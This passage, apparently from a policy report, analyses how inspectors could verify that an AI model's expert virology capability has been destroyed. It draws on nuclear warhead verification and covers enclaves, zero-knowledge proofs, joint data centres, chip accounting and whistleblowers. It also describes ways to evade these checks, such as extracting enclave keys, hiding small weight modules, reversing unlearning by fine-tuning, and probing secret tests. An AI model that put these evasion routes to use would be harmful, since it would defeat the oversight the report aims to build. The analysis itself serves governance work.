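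The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such a system between 1996 and 2002 through the Trilateral Initiative. Shea writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the aim was to let the two countries place secret forms of weapons material under IAEA monitoring irreversibly and indefinitely. The equipment, called AVNG, counted neutrons and measured gamma rays from a closed container. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification*, it checked whether the object inside contained plutonium, which isotopes the plutonium consisted of, and how much there was. An inspector could learn that the mass was above an agreed minimum without learning the exact mass.

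Smith records in *AVNG* that all three parties worked on the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and the Russian weapons institute VNIIEF built and demonstrated it. The demonstration took place in 2009, seven years after the Initiative ended. Shea recalls that elections brought in new governments in both countries, which decided to "call it a success, and walk away". Shea and Rockwood write in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement the parties drafted could still serve as a basis for a future one.

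Once the parties have fixed the thresholds for a list of attributes, the warhead's owner knows exactly which kinds of cheating the equipment will miss, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. A company that knew the virology questions and the pass mark would be in the same position. Keeping the questions secret reduces this problem, but it also gives the inspector something to hide, which the Trilateral Initiative's inspectors did not have.

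### How each side comes to trust the equipment

Glaser and colleagues distinguish certification, the owner's check that the equipment will not leak secrets, from authentication, the inspector's check that the equipment works as designed and that its results are genuine measurements. The two checks conflict because whichever side was last alone with the equipment could have altered it.

Britain and Norway tried to resolve this by designing a barrier together. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so British experts could not discuss real warhead measurements with it. The UK government says the team used cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, in place of weapons material so everyone could freely discuss the technical problems. The two countries also rehearsed inspections in 2009. Norway played a nuclear state called Torland, and the British played inspectors from a country called Luvania who monitored the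 dismantlement of a mock weapon. The following year, the countries began an exercise with the roles reversed.

Joint design lets both sides check the plans, but one side could still build a box that departs from them. Random selection reduces this risk. If the inspector supplies ten supposedly identical detectors, the owner can pick five at random to take apart and use the others. A single altered detector would go unexamined half the time, but if all ten were altered, a competent examination would reveal it. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes a safeguard for the inspector, who makes detectors with a complex internal structure and records how each one scatters laser light, so the owner cannot secretly substitute another.

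### Measuring a warhead without recording its design

An information barrier collects the secret data and then hides it, so anyone who tampers with the electronics might extract it. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a method that never records the secret.

A beam of neutrons passes through the object and hits an array of detectors, which would normally record a picture of the object's interior. But before the inspection, the owner secretly preloads the detectors with a negative of the picture that a genuine warhead would produce.

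Suppose the parties have agreed on a total of 5,000 counts, and a genuine warhead would add 3,200 counts at one detector. The owner preloads the difference:

> 5,000 − 3,200 = 1,800 counts

The inspector sees only the total of 5,000, not the preload of 1,800 or the 3,200 counts the beam added. Behind a denser part of the warhead, the beam might add only 2,100 counts to a preload of 2,900, and that detector would also read 5,000. A genuine warhead therefore produces the same reading at every detector, which the inspector could have predicted without measuring anything.

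A fake that let through 3,700 neutron counts at the first detector would produce a total of 5,500, which is 500 more than the expected 5,000. Random variation in a count of 5,000 is typically about √5,000, or 71, so the excess would be hard to explain by chance.

Random variation could also reveal the secret if the preload were exactly 1,800 every time. A count of 3,200 typically varies by about 57, so the total would also vary by 57, instead of the 71 expected for a count of 5,000. An inspector with many measurements could work back from this to 3,200. The owner avoids this by making the preload with neutrons too, so that it also varies randomly. The variances then add up to 1,800 + 3,200 = 5,000, the same as with no object present.

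The owner could still match a fake warhead with a fake preload of 1,300, for a total of 5,000. To prevent this, the inspector also measures a trusted reference warhead and decides at random which preloaded array goes with which object. If the inspector swaps the arrays, the reference gives 4,500 and the fake gives 5,500. A cheating owner has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping detection in one round and a 1 in 32 chance over five, roughly in line with the 95% confidence that Glaser (2015) gives for the fifth round.

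### A test with metal cubes

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method on two-inch steel and aluminium cubes arranged in patterns under a metal hood. Their seven detectors had no electronics and instead contained tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. For each pattern, they added up ten exposures, for a total of about 1,200 bubbles per detector.

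With the correct pattern, the counts scattered around the agreed total as expected. The researchers then tried four fakes. A mirror image, a pattern with an extra steel cube and a pattern with one missing all stood out clearly. The fourth, with an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was harder to detect. A genuine item would produce a result at least that unusual about once in 77 tests, so the researchers recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests. They used no nuclear material and tested only one orientation and one neutron energy.

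Inspectors would have to manage similar error rates in a larger inspection. Philippe and colleagues consider a test with ten items, including the reference, and a 10% chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed. They calculate that an owner using the best cheating strategy would escape detection in a single round 19% of the time. Repeating the test would lower that chance.

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out that a failed test can reveal a secret, because any result other than a blank picture exposes part of the preload. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would read 1,800, subtract it from 5,000 and learn the secret value. Slight misalignments could also leak a little information in each test, and these leaks could add up over many inspections. One remedy they suggest is to mix up the detectors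 before counting, so that the inspector cannot tell which part of the picture was wrong.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes a later experiment that hides the object behind a filter of secret composition. The inspector can infer at most the combined mass and isotopes of the object and the filter. These totals set upper limits for the object alone, which the owner can make uninformative by choosing a thick enough filter. The same standard is useful for AI inspections, where the parties can accept some leakage if they know how little it could reveal.

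### The reference warhead and its AI equivalent

The method depends on the reference warhead being genuine. Marleau and colleagues saw no way to avoid this requirement, because ten identical objects could all be empty containers. Philippe and colleagues suggest taking the reference from a deployed missile of the inspector's choice. A state is unlikely to keep fake warheads on its missiles in case an inspector picks one.

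For the original virology model, the company's live service could serve the same purpose as the deployed missile. An inspector could choose a machine that was answering customers and have trusted equipment fingerprint its weights. Customers would complain about a dummy model, so the fingerprint would very likely come from the real one. The inspector could then check that the file presented for destruction matched it. This comparison is easier than the nuclear one because digital files either match exactly or do not.

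A model that the company never released has no such history. Inspectors would have to establish that it was genuine by testing what it could do and checking its training records.

The retained model is harder still, because nobody has a certified example of a frontier model without expert-level virology ability. The nearest equivalent is the illustrative treaty clause's reference model, which inspectors could watch the developer train on filtered data. Comparing the two models' test results would leave uncertainty, and inspectors could not rely on an exact match.

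### Trusted execution environments in 2026

A trusted execution environment is the closest thing in computing to an information barrier. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret key. When a program starts in the protected area, the processor computes a fingerprint of the program and uses the key to sign a certificate containing it. A remote inspector can check the signature to learn which program produced the result, as long as the key is still secret.

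Researchers have extended this to whole evaluations of language models. Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* presents PAL\*M, a system that runs on an Intel processor with protected memory and an Nvidia H100 chip. Its certificate ties together the fingerprints of the model, the test questions and the result. Someone who has only the fingerprints can confirm that this model got this score on these questions.

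The team tested PAL\*M on three open models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B. Producing the certificates added between 0.12% and 10.11% to the running time of an evaluation, and at most 1.35% to that of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning result is encouraging for a removal agreement because a relearning test is a fine-tuning run. But these figures measure speed on small public models, and they do not show how the system would perform against a government trying to defeat it.

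The main danger is the chip's owner, which has the hardware in its own building and can take as long as it likes to attack it. In 2025, academic researchers used inexpensive equipment to tap the connection between processor and memory in servers with Intel's protected environments, and extracted signing keys. With such a key, the virology company could sign a certificate for a test it never ran. It might also be able to read the inspector's questions as they passed through memory.

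A state could compromise a chip before it is installed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside chips, and warns that states may have to replace insecure chips. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, nobody can check the complete structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. China would therefore have to trust that Intel and Nvidia had not given the American government a backdoor, and the United States would have the same worry about chips from Huawei.

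Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of confidential evaluation to be available soon but doubted that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. That still seems right. A certificate from a trusted execution environment is good evidence when a regulator inspects a company in its own country, but verification between rival states also requires physical security.

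### Zero-knowledge proofs of model runs

An inspector can check a zero-knowledge proof without trusting the company's hardware or seeing the model's weights. The company runs the model on its own machines and produces a mathematical proof that the committed weights gave a particular answer to a particular question.

The cost has fallen a great deal but is still high. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, compare several systems:

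| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time for each proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One run of a model | 81 million weights | About an hour |
| zkLLM | One run of a model | 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of training a small add-on | 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |

Proofs for 1,273 multiple-choice questions, at 15 minutes each, would take a single prover about 13 days. Proofs for 10,000 training steps at VeriLoRA's speed would take about 29 days. A company could divide this work among several machines, but frontier models have hundreds of billions of weights, so each proof would take much longer.

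Another difficulty is that these proof systems work with exact numbers, whereas AI chips round their results at each step. The company therefore has to convert its model into a slightly different form before it can prove anything. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this conversion acceptable for proving a single answer but not for proving how a company trained a model, because a training proof has to show that the chips performed one specific sequence of operations.

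A design published in June 2026 would check the chips' actual arithmetic during pretraining. The developer would commit to its data, program and starting weights, and devices on the network would record fingerprints of the traffic between machines. During training, the inspector would pick random steps and demand proofs for those steps only. The proposal estimates that a working prototype would take about three years and add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training, compared with an earlier estimate that proofs would make training some 500,000 times as expensive. Nobody had built the system when these estimates were published. The proposal lists 13 open problems, and the design does not yet cover mixtures of experts.

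If the design worked, it would be most useful to a company that chose to retrain its model on filtered data. The company could prove that the agreed filter had processed the training set, without revealing the rest of the data or the shape of the model.

A more basic limitation of zero-knowledge proofs is that they can't keep a virology test secret from the company. They hide the company's weights from the inspector, but the company needs the questions to run the model on them. The inspector could reveal the questions only after the company had committed to its weights, so that the company couldn't train against them for that inspection. But the company would then have a list of hazardous questions, and the inspector would need new ones next time. Another cryptographic technique, multi-party computation, lets two parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing that data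 to each other. It could in principle protect both the weights and the questions, but Asokan groups it with zero-knowledge proofs as too inefficient for this work.

### A jointly verified data centre

The parties could keep both secrets and still run a large relearning test by using a neutral data centre, which *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes that they build, maintain and secure together. The company's data centre would produce commitments to the models it ran. The neutral one would receive the weights, check them against the commitments and run the inspector's secret tests on them.

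This improves on a trusted execution environment in the company's building because the company is never alone with the equipment. Guards and cameras from both sides could watch for anyone attaching a probe. Even a compromised chip would have difficulty sending the weights anywhere without an outside connection. The agreement could also forbid anyone to take equipment out.

The parties could choose the servers at random, as with the neutron detectors. Suppose they buy 100 servers and take 20 apart. If somebody has tampered with ten, the chance of missing all ten is about 9.5%. But they would miss a single altered server 80% of the time, so they would still need the guards and the isolation.

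The company also has to be sure that the secret test does nothing but test the model, because a malicious program could extract valuable information about the weights and disguise it as a test result. A sensible arrangement is to let both sides read the program in advance and keep only the questions secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* also calls for research on "meta-evaluations", which would show that a private test does what its owner claims.

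The facility could run on 128 H100 chips, so the building need not be enormous. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen could just about hold a one-terabyte model, but training it would take several times as much memory, and 128 chips would provide about ten terabytes. They could use the clause's relearning budget of 10^22 FLOP in a little over two days if they ran at 40% of their top speed, a typical rate for training. (The MIRI draft's estimate of a week for 16 chips is based on more than twice that speed.) At the 2025 price given earlier, the 128 chips would cost about $4 million, plus the building and its security.

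The politics of a testing facility may be harder than the engineering. Some country has to host it, and if that country's government left the agreement, it could seize whatever was inside. The facility would also attract spies because it would hold both valuable weights and hazardous test questions. The parties could limit the damage by bringing in one model at a time and erasing it as soon as the test was over.

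### One inspection of the virology model

Suppose the company has used unlearning to make its retained model, and inspectors want to know whether the model's virology knowledge is gone and how easily it would come back. An inspection in the joint data centre could work as follows, using invented scores.

1. **Commitment.** The company gives the inspectors a fingerprint of the retained model. The inspectors give the company a fingerprint of their questions and training texts. Neither side can now change its files in response to the other's.
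2. **Choice of server.** The inspectors pick at random some of the machines that serve customers and confirm that their weights match the fingerprint. This makes it harder for the company to submit a specially cleaned model and keep selling a different one.
3. **Delivery.** Each side brings its files in encrypted form. The facility decrypts them internally and checks them against the fingerprints. It also loads the reference model.
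4. **Working test.** The retained model takes a general exam and translates some contracts. It scores within a point of the company's commercial service, so the company has not submitted a broken model.
5. **Secret questions.** The retained model answers 27% of the virology questions correctly, and the reference model answers 26%.
6. **Relearning test.** The facility trains copies of both models on hazardous texts, within the agreed budget and with a range of settings. On fresh questions, the retained model scores 31% after 100 steps, 44% after 1,000 and 58% after 10,000. The reference model scores 30%, 42% and 57%.
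7. **Result.** The gap never exceeds two points, and the agreement allows four. At a time fixed in advance, the facility displays the word "pass".
8. **Erasure.** The facility overwrites its memory and drives with random data. The equipment stays in the building.

If the model had failed, the facility would have displayed "fail" without the scores, and the company could reasonably ask what had gone wrong. The agreement could allow the facility to also display which stage the model failed: the working test, the secret questions or the relearning test.

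Some cases will need judgement. For example, a retained model might fail by a fraction of a point, or do well on one alarming topic and badly on the rest. Human experts could review the details, but they would learn secrets that they could later reveal. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could do the evaluation and report only its conclusion. They acknowledge that this depends on favourable progress in AI. Each side would also first have to make sure that the other had not secretly influenced the AI evaluator.

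### How much a pass or fail can reveal

The parties can put an exact limit on what the official answers reveal. One yes-or-no answer has two possible outcomes, two answers have four possible sequences, and k answers have 2^k. Whatever the weights are, the inspector ends up with one of these sequences. The most the inspector can do is sort all possible models into 2^k groups and find out which group this one belongs to. The information gained is therefore at most:

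> log₂(2^k) = k bits

The limit holds even if the inspector chooses each test after seeing the previous answer. It also holds if the test program is malicious, as long as only the k answers leave the building.

A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10^12 bits. Ten years of monthly inspections, each giving a yes-or-no answer, would reveal at most 120 bits, which is too few to reconstruct the model.

More detailed results reveal more information. An exact score out of 1,273 has 1,274 possible values and carries up to 10.3 bits, while a list of which questions the model got right carries up to 1,273 bits. A malicious program could also send ten more bits if it could delay the result by any whole number of minutes from 0 to 1,023, so the facility should display the result at a fixed time.

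However, the limit applies only to the amount of information, not its value. A single bit could reveal whether the company had trained on stolen data or adopted a particular secret design. The company therefore needs to know what each answer would reveal, and the best way to find out is to read the test program.

The inspector's secrets leak at the same rate, since the company also sees the results. The company could submit slightly different models and use the passes and failures to work out what the test covers. If one topic out of 1,000 were causing the failures, ten well-chosen submissions could identify it. Each failure would bring penalties and closer scrutiny, so the company could not do this freely. Drawing new questions for every inspection would also make what it learned less useful.

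A failed inspection at the joint data centre would reveal less than one using the neutron method, where the picture exposes part of the preload. But the data centre has to hold the complete weights during the test, whereas the neutron detectors never record a picture of the warhead. The limit of k bits would offer no protection if someone broke into the data centre's computers.

### What exists today

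| Part of the inspection | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Commitments to files | Ordinary cryptography, ready to use |
| Signed evaluations and fine-tuning runs in protected hardware | Demonstrated on models with up to 8 billion weights |
| Protected hardware that resists a state with physical access | Doubtful with existing chips |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a single model run | Demonstrated with up to 13 billion weights |
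| Zero-knowledge proof of frontier pretraining | A design, with a prototype estimated at three years |
| Jointly verified data centre | A proposal that still needs a detailed plan |
| Secret virology questions | Available in part, with no agreed pass mark |

In 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also lists small trusted clusters among the things governments still have to build.

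Simpler arrangements could come sooner. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often substitute for advanced technology. Two governments could put ordinary servers, bought at random, in a locked room with no network connections, post guards from both sides and search everyone who left. They could shred the servers after the test. Destroying $4 million worth of chips at each inspection would be expensive for a regulator, but it would cost far less than pretraining a frontier model again.

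The security of such a room would still depend on people. A guard could smuggle out a drive, and a ten-gigabyte virology module would fit on a fingernail-sized memory card. The parties could first rehearse the procedure with an open model and harmless questions, as Britain and Norway rehearsed with cobalt. This would help them find out which side's guards were easier to deceive before they brought anything valuable into the room.

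## Finding hidden copies and preventing the capability from being rebuilt

The tests in a joint data centre cover only the model that the company brings. If someone has kept a copy of the original, the company can pass every test and still have a model with expert knowledge of virology.

### How small a copy can be

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, takes up one terabyte. If 2% of those weights form the virology module, its size is:

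> 1,000,000,000,000 × 0.02 × 1 byte = 20 gigabytes

That fits on an ordinary memory stick. The 2% is an assumption, but the shares in experimental designs are not much higher. The copied experts in Jin and colleagues' version of Qwen3.5 made up about 3% of all its experts, and each GRAM module had about 6% as many weights as the whole model. Even at 6%, the module would be only 60 gigabytes.

Running a large model takes more equipment than storing it. A one-terabyte model needs about 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues put the power draw of one H100 at 700 watts, so 16 would draw about 11 kilowatts, which a small office could supply. A commercial service with millions of users would need thousands of chips.

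How much this difference helps inspectors depends on the capability. A hacking campaign that ran thousands of copies at once would need a lot of hardware, but a weapons team seeking expert advice on a virus might need only a few answers a day, which one running copy could supply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that a frontier model may be dangerous even without running at large scale. Sixteen H100s is also the most that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities, so a hidden copy that needs that many could run without exceeding the limit.

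A hidden module is harder to detect in use than a hidden model. The company legally owns the retained model and runs it on declared chips. The experiments with removable modules showed that an owner can reattach one with little effort, and the chips would then appear to be doing permitted work. To detect the module, inspectors would have to check at random moments which weights the machines had loaded.

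### Counting chips

Because a file is easy to hide, most proposals rely on finding the chips needed to use it. Chips take up space, consume power and come from a few manufacturers.

Inspectors would start with a register of AI chips. Every owner would report how many chips it had and where they were, and the register would be updated after every sale. Scher and colleagues propose comparing these reports with manufacturers' sales records, satellite images, electricity data and information about smuggling. Inspectors would then visit suspicious sites. They could also follow randomly chosen chips from the factory to their destruction, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes.

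These methods work much better for large clusters. Scher and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Under their timetable, authorities would therefore register the largest sites on the first day and clusters of 1,000 chips by the tenth, but would have until the second year to register clusters of 16.

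Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would make 6,250 groups of 16. Most of these chips are presumably doing ordinary commercial work, but inspectors would have to find them to confirm that.

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they can check how its chip-hours were used (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). The owner declares what the chips did, and inspectors rerun random samples of the declared work on computers they trust. They also measure the data centre's power consumption and compare it with what the declared work should have needed. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the chip-hours, few are left for secret work.

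Accounting for nearly all of a data centre's computing would not rule out a hidden copy. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. A hidden copy running on 16 of those chips would use 11,520 chip-hours, or 0.16%. If the inspectors' measurements were accurate to within 1%, six copies could run continuously within the margin of error. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that power sensors could miss small-scale use for this reason. An honest company could also fail the check if its chips worked less efficiently than inspectors had assumed.

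More direct methods, such as encrypting the weights so that only monitored chips can read them, might detect small-scale use. But this would probably require more secure chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing four million existing ones, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. Encryption also wouldn't stop someone from using an unencrypted copy made earlier, which would run on any unmonitored chips with enough memory.

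### Where the weights have been

Inspectors would have an easier job if the weights had never left one building. Scher and Thiergart consider keeping them there the most promising way to know about every running copy of a model. They estimate that the necessary security would take one to five years to develop. That security would have to stop both the company's own staff and the host country's government from taking a copy.

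Limiting how much data can leave the building each day would slow down theft. Scher and Thiergart discuss such limits for another purpose, which is to stop separate groups of chips from training a model together. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day would be enough to send 1,000 words to each of about 1.5 million users. Somebody who secretly used the entire connection would need 100 days to send out a one-terabyte model, which would give inspectors or customers time to notice. A 20-gigabyte module could leave in two days, so the company should keep the module under tighter control than the rest of the model, perhaps on machines with no outside connection.

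Few existing models have such a well-documented history. For an older model, inspectors would have to assemble one from backup logs, cloud contracts and invoices. If a supplier had billed the company for storing 40 terabytes and the declared files came to 31, the company would have to explain the other nine. Financial records are harder to falsify consistently because suppliers have their own copies, but they wouldn't reveal a copy of the model saved to a memory stick.

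### What training records can show

A company may also have models it never declared. A method called proof of training data can help inspectors find them. The developer hands over the full record of a training run, and inspectors replay short stretches of the training between checkpoints and test the record for forgery.

On its own, a valid record shows only how the company produced one declared model. To show that the list of models is complete, inspectors have to combine the records with chip accounting:

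1. The chip register gives the total number of chip-hours available.
2. The training records show how many of them each declared model used.
3. Other records account for the chip-hours spent on serving customers and on experiments.
4. Inspectors subtract all of these from the total and ask what the company could have trained with the remainder.

Suppose the company had 10,000 H100s for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 1.2% of the total. If the records accounted for 99% of the chip-hours, inspectors could rule out a secret run of that size. A secret fine-tuning run of 10^20 FLOP would take 28 chip-hours, about a millionth of the total, which is too little for any practical accounting system to detect.

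Training records also help inspectors find missing checkpoints. If the training program saved one every 1,000 steps for 500,000 steps, there should be 500. A company that lists 480 for destruction has to account for the other 20. The records cannot show how many times somebody copied each checkpoint, because copying a file is not part of training.

### People who might know

When someone makes a hidden copy, other people may find out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who build and maintain data centres.

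A whistleblower programme has to protect people whose government may be watching their phones and computers. Under one proposal, the company would regularly send all relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the company could not tell who had reported something. Employees could read the parts of the company's declaration about their own work and point out anything false. An engineer might recognise that a checkpoint was missing from the declaration without knowing where it had gone.

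Whistleblowers could also receive money or asylum. The SEC, the American financial regulator, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Its rewards are 10% to 30% of the resulting fines.

The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know. If each of n people has an independent chance p of reporting the copy in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is:

> 1 − (1 − p)^n

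If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, a secret known to 500 people has a 99.3% chance of coming out within a year. If only five people know, the chance is 4.9% in one year and about 39% over ten. The real figure for a small group is probably lower, because the owner would choose people it trusted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also judges that methods based on personnel are unlikely to be reliable against small-scale use, because so few people are involved.

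Interviews can begin quickly, but they depend on people contradicting one another or the records, and a few well-prepared people may be able to agree on a story. Fewer people could also be involved as AI systems take over more engineering. One suggestion is to train those systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them, although the owner could try to remove that training.

Intelligence agencies can look for a copy without the owner's cooperation. They may struggle to prove what they find, because other governments cannot easily check the evidence and the agencies will want to protect their sources. An agency that broke into a network and took the weights as proof would create another copy. Agencies may have a better chance of detecting a weapons programme that uses a hidden virology model than of finding the model itself, because the programme needs laboratories, materials and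 biologists, which are all harder to hide than a file.

Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible several of these methods are and how long each would take to design and put in place:

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed | Main gap when looking for hidden copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | High | Under 1 year | Small clusters and smuggled chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year | A few loyal people can keep a secret |
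| Interviews | High | Under 1 year | People can lie |
| Keeping weights in one data centre | Medium | 1–5 years | Insiders, and copies made earlier |
| Restrictions built into nearly all AI chips | Medium | 2–6 years | Models that run on consumer hardware |

These are quick estimates, most of them made with low confidence, and they assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. A "high" rating means that there is no major technical obstacle to setting up the method, not that the method would probably find a hidden copy.

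Inspectors will also get tips they cannot confirm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that they first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspected site more closely, and in extreme cases demand that the owner switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. Switching off declared chips would stop the owner from using a hidden module on them, but not from running a hidden copy elsewhere.

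### Weights that are already public

If a developer has published the weights of a dangerous model, inspectors cannot confirm that every copy has been destroyed. People in many countries may have downloaded the weights, and there may be no complete list of them. The developer can release a safer version, but this does not change the copies people already have.

In 2026, Jin and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to restore most of the hazardous biology knowledge that unlearning had suppressed in the open model Qwen3.5. By the usual rule for estimating compute, this takes at most 5.3 × 10^19 FLOP, which 16 H100s could supply in about an hour at the speed assumed in the MIRI draft. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that no existing defence could stop a determined attacker with a model's weights from bypassing the rules its developer trained it to follow. Filtering the data before training protects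 better, but it is useful only if the developer has never published an unfiltered version.

Controls on chips could still limit how people use a published model, depending on its size. Scher and Thiergart think controlling use might be feasible, though very difficult, if the model needs more than 64 advanced chips, and probably infeasible if it runs on consumer hardware. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the MIRI draft's limit for new models, but at one byte per weight, its 120 billion weights would fit in the memory of two H100s.

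An agreement can require websites to stop distributing a dangerous model and companies to stop offering it as a service. These measures would make the model less convenient to get, but would not stop a state or a determined group from getting it. Negotiators should therefore check what is already public before they demand that a model be destroyed. If an open model is just as capable in virology as a company's private model, destroying the private one would remove very little danger.

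### How soon somebody could rebuild it

Even if every copy is gone, the owner could train a new model, and this gets cheaper as developers find better algorithms and data. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a constant factor each year, the waiting time is:

> years = log(compute needed today ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly factor)

Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, based on past progress in language models. Researchers have also published higher estimates, of about six and even up to 60. For a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, the results are:

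| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |

The first target is the MIRI draft's cap on new training runs, and the second is the threshold at which developers must report them.

Where the rate falls in this range affects what an agreement can achieve. At the slowest rate, the parties would have about six years before a replacement needed so little compute that it could be trained without being reported. At the fastest, they would have less than two. A rate of 60 probably could not continue for many years, so it is more useful as a short-term warning than as a forecast. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the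 compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

A ban on research into better algorithms, like the one in the MIRI draft, would lengthen these times if states could enforce it. Without one, monitoring would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters. If the computing power needed fell by a factor of three each year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and about two after two years. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

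The table applies to an owner that has destroyed the whole model and must start again. If an owner keeps the general weights, protection against rebuilding depends on how well the retained model resists relearning the capability.

The owner may also have saved the old model's answers to train a successor. Roland and colleagues used 40 million tokens of virology text for training. A collection of that size would take up about 160 megabytes, less than a hundredth of the 20-gigabyte module. An agreement should list such collections for destruction along with the weights. Inspectors could also examine records of what the company asked the model in the months before it was deleted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing a model's inputs and outputs adds around 0.01% or less to the cost of running it. But the records could contain customers' private data, so inspectors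 would need a confidential way to search them.

The company's engineers could also use what they remember to save a lot of time on a second attempt. An agreement can forbid them to repeat the work and let inspectors interview them periodically. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the most advanced AI research, which makes it possible to keep track of many of them. Many more people, however, know how to fine-tune an existing model.

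### How long monitoring must last

Missiles and chemical weapons deteriorate in storage, but an owner can keep a hidden copy working indefinitely by moving the file to a new drive every few years. Even after ten years without a discovery, inspectors therefore have little reason to think that a hidden copy has become unusable.

A hidden copy gives its owner less of an advantage as training gets cheaper, because more people can build an equivalent model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that states probably cannot stop a given capability from eventually spreading. In that view, verification gives them time to prepare defences. For dangerous virology, these might include better vaccines and stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders.

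How long monitoring lasts should therefore depend on measured progress as well as the calendar. The illustrative clause sets a period of ten years, but if the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a replacement for a model of 10^25 FLOP would drop below the reporting level after little more than six years. Counting chips would then be much less useful, unless the parties had lowered the limits. Relearning tests and whistleblower programmes would still be worthwhile, because they cost relatively little and do not depend on finding large clusters. The parties should estimate the rate of progress every year. If the yearly factor were close to 60, the cap on new training runs would need to change before the first annual review.
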